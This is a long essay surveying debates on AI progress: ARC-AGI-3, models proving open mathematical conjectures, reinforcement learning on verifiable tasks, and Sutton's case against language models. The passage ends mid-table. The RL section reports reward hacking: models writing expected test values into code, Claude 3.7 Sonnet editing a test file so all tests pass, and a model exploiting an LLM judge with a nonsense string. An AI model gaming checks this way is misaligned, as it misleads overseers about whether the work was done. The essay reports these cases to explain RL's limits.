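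Astra's notes revived the argument over who had been right. As it played each game, Astra recorded the rules and the positions of objects in an algebraic shorthand that it made up. Marcus (2026) had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he took the notes as vindication. He also complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. The notes do suggest that symbols help, but Astra devised its own notation, whereas Chollet had expected researchers to build a search system with neural networks inside it.

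The organisers do not consider Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, even if the player has to discover them, and much of life has neither.

### Why models that knew so much had discovered nothing

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would notice that two conditions shared a cause and that a cure for one might help with the other. Amodei answered that the models knew a great deal but were not yet skilled enough to put it together.

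Patel raised the question again in both April 2025 interviews. Alexander doubted that people make such connections automatically either, and gave etymology as an example. People know thousands of words without noticing that two of them share a root, yet the link seems obvious once somebody points it out.

This explains why discoveries should be rare, but Patel knew of none made by models, even though they had read far more than any person. People do occasionally make such discoveries. In 1988 the information scientist Don Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine by comparing two sets of medical papers that hardly cited each other.

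Kokotajlo asked whether anyone had trained a model to make discoveries. Developers had trained models to predict text and then to be helpful assistants, and neither kind of training rewards a model for looking for unexplored connections. He thought the ability might appear soon after a company tried to produce it. Erdil was less hopeful, and told Patel that no model had come up with a mathematical idea of any interest.

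A year later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above one. The model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

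By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point in a space to a point in the same space. According to the conjecture, such a map can be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches volume around each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Checking the counterexample only requires working out the determinant and confirming that two different points end up in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

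Faisal mentions two larger results that followed, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

No model could have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them. The models may have recombined techniques from their training data, but mathematicians also work that way. Chollet himself had told Patel that proving a theorem involves a lot of pattern matching, guided by the shape of proofs the mathematician has seen before. A definition of "recall" broad enough to cover the Jacobian counterexample would therefore not distinguish language models from people.

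The mathematics also shows that ARC was an unreliable guide to whether AI could make discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if removing any single link from a network would never cut off part of it, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls this contrast scandalous. Proving a theorem draws on the large body of mathematics the model has studied, while ARC-AGI-3's games are designed so that such knowledge doesn't help. An AI could therefore contribute to research well before it could cope with an unfamiliar game, so a low ARC score was weak evidence that AGI would arrive late.

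Erdil's remark has held up better than it might seem, if by an idea of interest he meant a new concept or question. The models solved these problems, but people had posed all of them, some generations ago. The ARC organisers make a similar distinction. According to Faisal, they think leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and they are designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

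Patel's medical example is different because it requires a model to notice a connection that nobody has asked about. Kokotajlo's answer explains why mathematics came first. A computer can often check a proof, so developers can reward a model for finding one, but they have no comparable way to check whether a question was worth asking.

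## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is enough

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic expected AI to master office work the way it was mastering maths, because developers would find a way to check the result and reward the model for getting it right. In May 2025 Douglas told Patel that the biggest change of the past year was that RL had finally worked in language models. He said that RL with good feedback could bring a model to the level of a human expert, although so far it had done so conclusively only in maths and competitive programming. He took this as proof that models could solve very difficult intellectual problems, but there was not yet proof that they could work for long periods.

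### One training step

Developers had earlier used RL to make chatbots more helpful by asking people which of two answers they preferred. Douglas said that people are bad judges of which answer is better, partly because they favour longer ones. RL on verifiable tasks replaces their opinion with a check that a program can run, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or testing code.

Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model attempts the same question several times, sometimes hundreds of times, and a program scores each attempt. In the simplest case a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then compares each score with the others:

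advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

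Models can also learn to pass a check without doing the task. Douglas said they sometimes work out what value a test expects and write it into their code. According to Dylan Patel and AJ, an outside evaluator found Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing the test file so that all the tests passed. Anthropic made this much rarer in Claude 4 by improving the training tasks, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model.

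### Where the first reward comes from

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that starts with little skill can stay stuck at this point almost indefinitely. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel about his early attempt at OpenAI to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked at random, and it earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Karpathy concluded that the agent had needed a language model first.

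Douglas made the same point with learning curves. In RL papers from around 2017, he said, the curve stays flat while the system works out how its world works, then rises sharply once it finds the easy rewards. A language model skips the flat part because pre-training has already taught it to solve some of the tasks. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group of eight in 125,000 will include a success it can learn from.

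This was also Douglas's answer to Erdil's comparison with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned two-player games, in which one side always wins, so there was always a reward to learn from. In most work, a system that doesn't understand language or the world can't earn any reward, so AlphaZero had no way to start learning. Language models can earn that first reward, which is a good reason to expect RL to take them further into ordinary work than it took AlphaZero.

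### Computer use in 2007, or 2019

Douglas thought computer use was like programming but slightly harder to score. He said models could already see a screen, mark the objects on it and reason about difficult concepts. He attributed their poor performance at computer use to researchers' priorities. Programming was valuable and easier to train, and researchers cared most about the tests of intelligence that impressed them personally, so they respected a model for beating them at a maths competition but not for being better at Excel.

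Patel compared computer use with the language models of 2007. He was referring to a simple word-prediction model that Google researchers trained on two trillion tokens that year, fifteen years before ChatGPT.

In his June essay, Patel gave three reasons for doubt. A model may have to do two hours' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. There is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. And even simple ideas take time to get working. Nearly two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason with RL.

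Long attempts delay training. If each update has to wait for its attempts to finish, 200 updates take a little over three hours when an attempt lasts a minute, but almost 17 days when it lasts two hours. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten any of them. Bricken thought models could avoid some of this delay by practising only the hard parts of a task, as people do. Dylan Patel and AJ add that agents on real websites run into captchas and other defences against bots, which interrupt training unpredictably.

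By June, though, Patel had moved his comparison for computer use from 2007 to the era of GPT-2, which came out in 2019, four years before GPT-4. That brought him much closer to Douglas's view, with a few years still between them.

### The Tsinghua study

Patel also asked whether RL was adding abilities or just "putting the blinders on" a model that already had them. He had in mind a Tsinghua University study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

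The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and that RL raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

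Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by chance. They concluded that RL had made the models better at choosing among lines of reasoning they already had. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand what it could solve.

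Douglas replied that the RL in the study had probably used far less computing power than the models' pre-training, and that computing power is a decent guide to how much new ability training adds. He argued that nothing about RL itself prevents it from teaching new things, since it had taken DeepMind's Go and chess programs beyond any human player. Patel asked why Anthropic was then reportedly spending only about $1 million on RL when base models cost hundreds of millions. Douglas said developers wanted to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run, as a space mission should wait for a faster ship, and that OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1.

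Bricken added that a monkey with a typewriter will eventually produce Shakespeare. Real tasks allow so many possible actions that reliably choosing sensible ones is most of the skill. This may be the better answer for forecasting when AI can do people's jobs, because an employer has little use for an assistant that is right once in 128 attempts unless something can identify the correct attempt.

### What later studies found

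Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch so that they knew what data each had been trained on. Pre-training included arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. RL on problems in this range improved the models' first-attempt accuracy on such problems but did not increase the number they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. RL on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, did enable them to solve problems they could not solve before. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were much harder.

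This fits how the training step works, because a model has nothing to learn from problems it always solves and gets no reward on problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to use the problems a model never solves. In each of three rounds, they showed a model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then returned to RL. On average, this raised the share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts at each by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. But the teacher supplied the new ideas, so this is not evidence that RL alone would have found them.

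Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build types of expression they had not seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three, four and five parts only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills.

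Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RL is enough depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments on three small language models, some that had mastered every component skill still failed to improve because they never happened to produce a complete solution during training.

Douglas was therefore right that RL can add abilities, but more computing power is not enough if the model cannot yet get close to the solution. The largest models now offer better evidence than the Tsinghua study could. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that scaling up RL lets a model do some tasks it previously could not, however long it was allowed to think. Nobody has tested whether a base model could have found the mathematical proofs of 2026 with enough attempts, but that seems very unlikely.

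### Supervision through a straw

Karpathy objected in October 2025 that models learn far too little from each attempt in RL. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. RL then reinforces everything the model did in those three, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields a single number as feedback. A person who had solved the problem would review their solution and decide which parts had worked.

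When reinforcement learning scores an attempt only as a success or failure, the result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. It carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. For a task the model completes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. In pre-training, by contrast, the model gets a signal at every token, as Bricken had pointed out.

Patel asked why developers did not reward each step. Karpathy said that nobody had a reliable way to automate it. Companies use another language model as the judge, but a model trained against a judge for long enough will find answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case, a model suddenly began earning perfect rewards on maths problems. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had not been trained on and happened to score at 100%. Developers can train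 the judge to reject that string, but there will always be others that it wrongly rewards.

Rewarding intermediate steps works when a program can check them. Zhang and colleagues used arithmetic problems for which they knew every correct intermediate result, and rewarding those results made the models more accurate and less prone to cheating. Most jobs don't have a known list of correct steps.

Karpathy mainly criticizes RL as inefficient. He told Patel that everything before RL was much worse, and that RL can discover solutions no person would think of. He expected three to five more major advances in training methods. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thought that RL could resemble human learning, but that AIs were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each experience. He considered both to be differences of degree that were improving.

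Developers can also compensate for an inefficient method by spending more on computing, as long as performance keeps improving. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve so closely that the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted its final performance. Such curves eventually level off, but larger models leveled off at higher scores.

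### A decade of building environments

To train a skill with RL, developers need an environment, which consists of tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to score the results. Patel asked whether they would have to build one for every skill, which could mean "a decade of grinding".

Douglas said this was a question of how to divide the budget. A company can pay experts to break a task into steps and reward the model for each one, or it can buy more chips and let the model keep trying until it reaches the final reward. In 2025 companies were spending far more on chips than on experts. Patel thought experts should be the better investment, because a model has to learn a skill only once for every copy to have it.

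Douglas also expected the need for separate environments to shrink. In GPT-2's time, developers got the best results by training a model for a single task, but GPT-4 was trained on so much varied text that it outperformed specialized models. He thought RL would also produce models that generalize as developers applied it to more kinds of task. As early evidence, he and Bricken described a version of Claude that investigates other models. Anthropic had secretly trained a model to misbehave and challenged its researchers to find out what was wrong. Claude found the problem without help, although nobody had used RL to train it as an investigator.

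Controlled studies have found less transfer than that. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised a model's score on problems about rotating polygons from 13% to about 80%, but performance stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits curves to the scores of a model that received RL only on maths. The curve for a maths benchmark reaches its midpoint after about 4,200 hours of processor time, while the curve for a programming benchmark takes more than a million. The programming estimate extrapolates too far to be trusted, but it suggests that the benefit spreads slowly.

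However, a little relevant pre-training data can make RL much more effective. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could apply familiar arithmetic to stories set in an unfamiliar context. RL failed to transfer the skill when that context made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but succeeded at 1%. If the same holds for large models, developers might need only a modest amount of pre-training data on each kind of work for RL to succeed.

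Meanwhile, companies have been doing the slow work of training models with RL. In 2025, Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 model with RL in more than 20 subject areas, according to Dylan Patel and AJ. In February 2026, Kantrowitz reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data supplier Scale AI was working mostly on RL.

Spending on computing power for RL has risen too. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major gains of late 2025 to larger RL runs. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model had used more computing power than pre-training its base model. Douglas had replied to the Tsinghua study that developers had barely begun to spend on RL, and he was optimistic partly because that spending could grow quickly from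 a tiny base. Both points were therefore out of date within a year.

### Work that no program can score

Douglas predicted that AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because scientific work has more steps that someone can verify. For work without a right answer, he suggested marking schemes. OpenAI had asked doctors to list what a good answer to a medical question should contain, and found that models could grade answers against these lists. Dylan Patel and AJ report that more than 260 doctors took part, and that OpenAI also used graded tasks of this kind to train Deep Research, its agent that writes research reports.

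Marking schemes extend RL well beyond maths and code, but Douglas saw a limit. He thought a model could probably apply any criteria that an ordinary person could, but that judging whether something was a wonderful piece of art was much harder. Marking schemes also rely on a model as the judge, so Karpathy's warning about exploiting the judge applies to them.

The gap was still there in 2026. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that OpenAI's best coding agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Karpathy credited this partly to tests that a program can score, and said that writing was much harder to judge. He added that companies put most of their staff on work like coding because business customers pay well for it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where developers have focused, as Douglas had said of computer use.

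By November, AI had solved famous mathematical problems, but METR and Epoch AI still found that models fell short on research that requires judgement. These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on checkable tasks will soon produce good judgement everywhere else.

### If progress stalled

Douglas and Bricken's strongest claim did not depend on transfer. Bricken said people should expect white-collar jobs to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped completely and developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that current algorithms were good enough, provided companies collected enough of the right data. He imagined pre-training a model on recordings of every screen in America, then using RL with simple, distant goals, such as making money on the internet.

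They argued that the cost of data and training would be trivial compared with the salaries. For example, a million people who each earn $60,000 cost their employers $60 billion a year. If $1 billion of data and training could replace them all, it would pay for itself in about six days.

Patel answered in his essay that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He accepted that AI would take over many tasks, but argued that a job is more than a collection of tasks. Claude 4 Opus could tidy his transcripts, yet he still paid a person to do it because the person learned what he liked and improved. He thought more data would change little for employers until models could learn on the job.

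Greenblatt also doubted that current algorithms would automate most white-collar work, but he disagreed about the reason. He thought simple extra training would probably fix AIs' failures on Patel's podcast tasks. He said that in most useful work, AIs failed because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own, before an inability to learn on the job became the main problem.

Progress did not stall, so nobody can judge either forecast as stated. The salary calculation shows that companies would pay for the training if it worked, but not that it would work. Douglas and Bricken's argument required a usable score for almost everything an office worker does, and eighteen months later developers still lacked one for much of it.

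## Richard Sutton's case that language models are a dead end

Douglas and Bricken assumed that reinforcement learning should start from a language model, which has already learned enough to earn some rewards. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks that is the wrong place to start. He defended this view to Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*. The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel's title for the episode.

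### The bitter lesson

Many people at AI companies justify scaling up language models by citing Sutton's own essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, the essay argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If computing power stayed fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program.

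The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that each time, building in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off. He wrote that the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

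LLMs look like another example of the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson", because they improve steadily as developers add computing power. Karpathy (2025) wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* that Sutton's essay had become almost a biblical text at the leading labs, where researchers ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled".

Sutton told Patel that LLMs use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs. LLMs would then be another example of his "bitter lesson", that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of computation.

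Sutton's argument stretches "The Bitter Lesson" a little. In the essay's losing methods, researchers built in their own understanding, whereas an LLM learns human knowledge from data through a general method. The essay also praises deep learning in speech recognition for using huge training sets. AlphaZero is a better precedent for Sutton's case. It learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started by learning from them.

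### The argument, step by step

Sutton's case in the interview can be set out as six premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a system without goals is merely behaving.
2. A goal determines which actions are right, and a learner finds them by acting and seeing what happens.
3. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response to its own actions.
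4. Predicting text therefore gives it no real goal, and nothing in normal use corrects it.
5. Prior knowledge is useful as a starting point only if there is some truth to check it against.
6. In practice, researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and more scalable methods overtake them.

Sutton concludes that AI should learn from experience from the beginning, and that an LLM is a poor base for it.

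Patel attacked the fourth premise first. He said that a model would predict a user's likely reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the prediction was wrong, and would not change as a result. Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton still did not count this as a prediction about the world.

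Patel then suggested that the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that they were "in some way given that goal to find the proof". But he thought maths was a special case, because it means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

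That concession weakens the argument considerably. If RL can give a language model a goal in maths, then the fourth premise applies to pre-training but not to everything developers build on it. The fifth is weaker too, since a checker can give the model feedback on whether its proof works. The argument then depends mostly on the sixth, and Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge is not bad in principle. He said it had always turned out badly in practice, and that he was speculating about why.

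Patel also thought children learn first by imitation, but Sutton said infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy. Nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a person in the Arctic could never work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, and has to copy the elders. Sutton agreed, but considered this a small addition to trial and error. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thought understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

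### The same words, used differently

Patel and Sutton often used the same word for different things:

| Word | Patel's use | Sutton's use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whatever training rewards, including predicting the next token | An outcome in the world that the system can influence |
| Prediction | Saying what is likely to come next | An expectation that changes the system when it proves wrong |
| World model | A representation rich enough to answer questions about the world | Knowledge of what will follow from each action |
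| Generalisation | Solving a wider class of problems | Finding, among several solutions that fit the training data, one that also works well elsewhere |
| Intelligence | What allows people to make semiconductors or reach the moon | Mostly what people share with other animals |

A commenter on the review *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* attributed much of the confusion to the last of these, and thought the conversation would have gone better if Sutton had said earlier that infants were his model of intelligence.

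Agreeing on definitions, such as what counts as a prediction, would not have settled whether a system's weights should keep changing while people use it, which is a question about how to build AI.

### The agent Sutton would build

Sutton described an agent with four parts. A policy chooses what to do in the current situation. A value function estimates how well things are going. Perception turns sensations into a summary of where the agent is now, and a transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action.

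The value function learns by temporal difference learning, a method Sutton invented. In its simplest form, after the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* and receives reward *r*, it adjusts its estimate *V* of the earlier situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and then estimates 70%. The game isn't over, so *r* is zero, but the estimate has risen by 0.2, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture. If α is 0.1, the program's estimate for the earlier position rises to 52%.

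Patel asked how this could work for someone founding a company, who may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton said each sign of progress makes success look more likely and so rewards the step that led to it. If these estimates of success are good, this would partly answer Karpathy's complaint that RL gives a whole attempt a single score. Karpathy was not convinced by this explanation for projects that long, and suspected people rely on something other than RL.

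A reward also seems too small a signal to teach a new employee everything about clients and colleagues. Sutton answered that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses, with reward as a small but crucial part.

Sutton's alternative to LLMs also needs a method that hasn't been invented yet. An agent that keeps learning must apply what it learns in one situation to others, and Sutton acknowledged that no current method does this well. When deep learning systems train on something new, they often lose some of what they had learned before. He credited the good generalisation people see in AI to researchers who adjust a system until it works.

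Five months before the interview, Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, described such agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). The agents would learn over months or years from a continuous stream of events, with rewards from the world instead of from people's opinions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep. If an expert scored its advice instead, the assistant could never discover a better approach that the expert didn't appreciate. The paper adds that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that people got past such ideas by running experiments.

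The paper is more favorable to LLMs than Sutton was on the podcast. Silver and Sutton thought that current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation, and that the shift to learning from experience may have begun with LLMs. Their leading example was AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human mathematics and then generated 100 million more through RL. This is very close to Patel's proposal to start with human knowledge and then add learning from experience.

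### Patel's second attempt

A week after the interview came out, Patel (2025) gave a stronger version of Sutton's case than Sutton had, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. In this version, LLMs use computation poorly by the standard of *The Bitter Lesson*. Most of the computing power an LLM uses goes into running it for users, and it learns nothing from that. Its training requires the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and even the RL that follows takes place in environments that people have built.

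Patel still disagreed that imitation and RL were different in kind. He described imitation as RL in which each attempt lasts one token, and the model earns more reward the better it predicts that token. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, and earns 1 for guessing it and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is *p*, and RL adjusts the weights in the direction

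∇p = p ∇log p.

Pre-training follows ∇log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for guessing that token would, on average, follow ∇*p*. For a single prediction, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. But the model's guess doesn't affect which token of the training text comes next, whereas an agent's action changes what happens to it afterwards. This is why Sutton denied that next-token prediction is a goal, and the similarity between the gradients doesn't remove his objection.

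Patel's stronger point was that human data can be a useful stage even if later systems do without it. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pre-training data to fossil fuels, which will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. AlphaGo started from human games and was still superhuman at Go, and AlphaZero needed much more computing power to do without them. Nobody knew how to train a model to solve olympiad problems by RL alone, either.

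The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support Patel, because the models behind them started from human text and went beyond what people knew. But Sutton had treated maths as a separate case, so GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is a better test of his objection. Astra learned those games from experience, although the games are small and it stored what it learned in its notes and working memory, not its weights.

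Patel conceded that Sutton had identified real gaps: LLMs don't learn continually, they need far too much data, and the supply of human data is limited. He said researchers overlook these gaps because every current model has them. He thought developers might add continual learning fairly simply, for instance by letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself, but he was unsure how well that would work.

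### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy doubted that Sutton's ideal algorithm, one that could learn everything from experience, exists. AlphaZero is one of two examples people usually offer as proof that it could, but Go is a closed world with simple rules, which Karpathy called a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

The other is animals, and Karpathy's counterexample was a newborn zebra, which can run across the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system would. Evolution has already given its brain a powerful starting point. Karpathy called pre-training "our crappy evolution" because AI developers can't rerun evolution but can use the internet to give their models a starting point.

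Karpathy concluded that developers are "summoning ghosts", imperfect imitations of people distilled from human documents, rather than building animals. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still transform the world, as aeroplanes did without becoming birds. He put double-digit percentage uncertainty on all this. He also agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn by supervised copying, and that people shape LLMs at every stage of training.

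When Karpathy came on the programme in October, Patel took Sutton's side. He argued that the roughly three gigabytes of human DNA could not record the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution, unlike pre-training, must pass on a way of learning more than the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought this was a fair objection, but replied that pre-training both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model reason and learn within a session. Although he belongs to the LLM camp, he had a worry much like Sutton's, that models rely too heavily on what they remember and do badly when a task takes them beyond it. He would therefore like to remove much of the knowledge and keep only the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core".

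The zebra example is good evidence against starting from nothing, but weaker evidence for starting from text, because zebras don't get their abilities by imitating documents.

### Oak Lab, and what the argument implies about dates

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI start-up, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. The company shares its name with OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design in which an agent plans with options, which are courses of action that extend over time. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) reports that Silver has also founded a company pursuing a similar approach.

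Sutton now sounds more conciliatory about where learning should start. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and said fluent language was about 20 or 25% of intelligence. He considered them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scaled enormously but will run into the limits of human data. He also said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge. Javed had no objection to pre-training either, as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

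Sutton and Javed were more critical of synthetic data, which labs generate to supplement human text. Sutton called it "a big mistake", because any program that generates it models a far smaller world than the real one. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. People would have to work out how to do this before they could generate the right training data, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them to work it out first.

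Oak Lab's first task is to stop new learning from destroying old knowledge. Sutton wants each weight in the network to have its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights hardly change with each new example. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights, and training would show which were useful. He hopes to have this working in the next couple of years.

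Patel still thinks developers may be able to add continual learning to existing LLMs. Javed said Oak Lab's methods would suit a language model too, but only if it were trained with them from scratch, because it has to learn how to learn as it acquires its knowledge.

Sutton gave Patel no date for AGI. He thinks the date depends on when somebody makes the missing inventions, which could be soon. In April 2025, he and Silver had called the move to learning from experience imminent. Accepting Sutton's vision also doesn't rule out LLMs reaching AGI early. Patel expects them to reach it first and then build successors on Sutton's principles.

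Oak Lab's closest thing to a forecast is about electricity. The lab wants to run a continually learning agent with a trillion parameters on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and Javed thought this possible in five to ten years. Sutton justified the estimate by saying that computing becomes a hundred times more efficient in that time. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves only tenfold in five years and takes the full ten to improve a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold gain would be enough only if the agent could run on 2,000 watts today, which Javed believes the right algorithm could achieve.

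## Whether AI can learn on the job

Sutton objected that language models learn nothing from being used. Patel, who defended them against much of Sutton's argument, had made a similar complaint in a June 2025 essay, after trying to use them in his own office. He wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though the tasks are short, self-contained and made up entirely of language, and so ought to suit a language model.

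It bothered Patel that the model's rating never rose. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked and what excited him. Repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions produced nothing like the same improvement. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence.

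Patel compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who has to read them and play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. The comparison slightly understates what language models can learn from instructions, because finger and breath control are hard to convey in words, while an editor can show most of what he wants in text.

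Models do improve within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its next suggestions are often good. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text it is given without any change to its weights. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his style.

### Four places to keep experience

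People have proposed several ways to make such learning last:

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full text of recent work | Everything beyond the limit, or after the session |
| Written memory | Notes that the model can reread in later sessions | Whatever the notes leave out |
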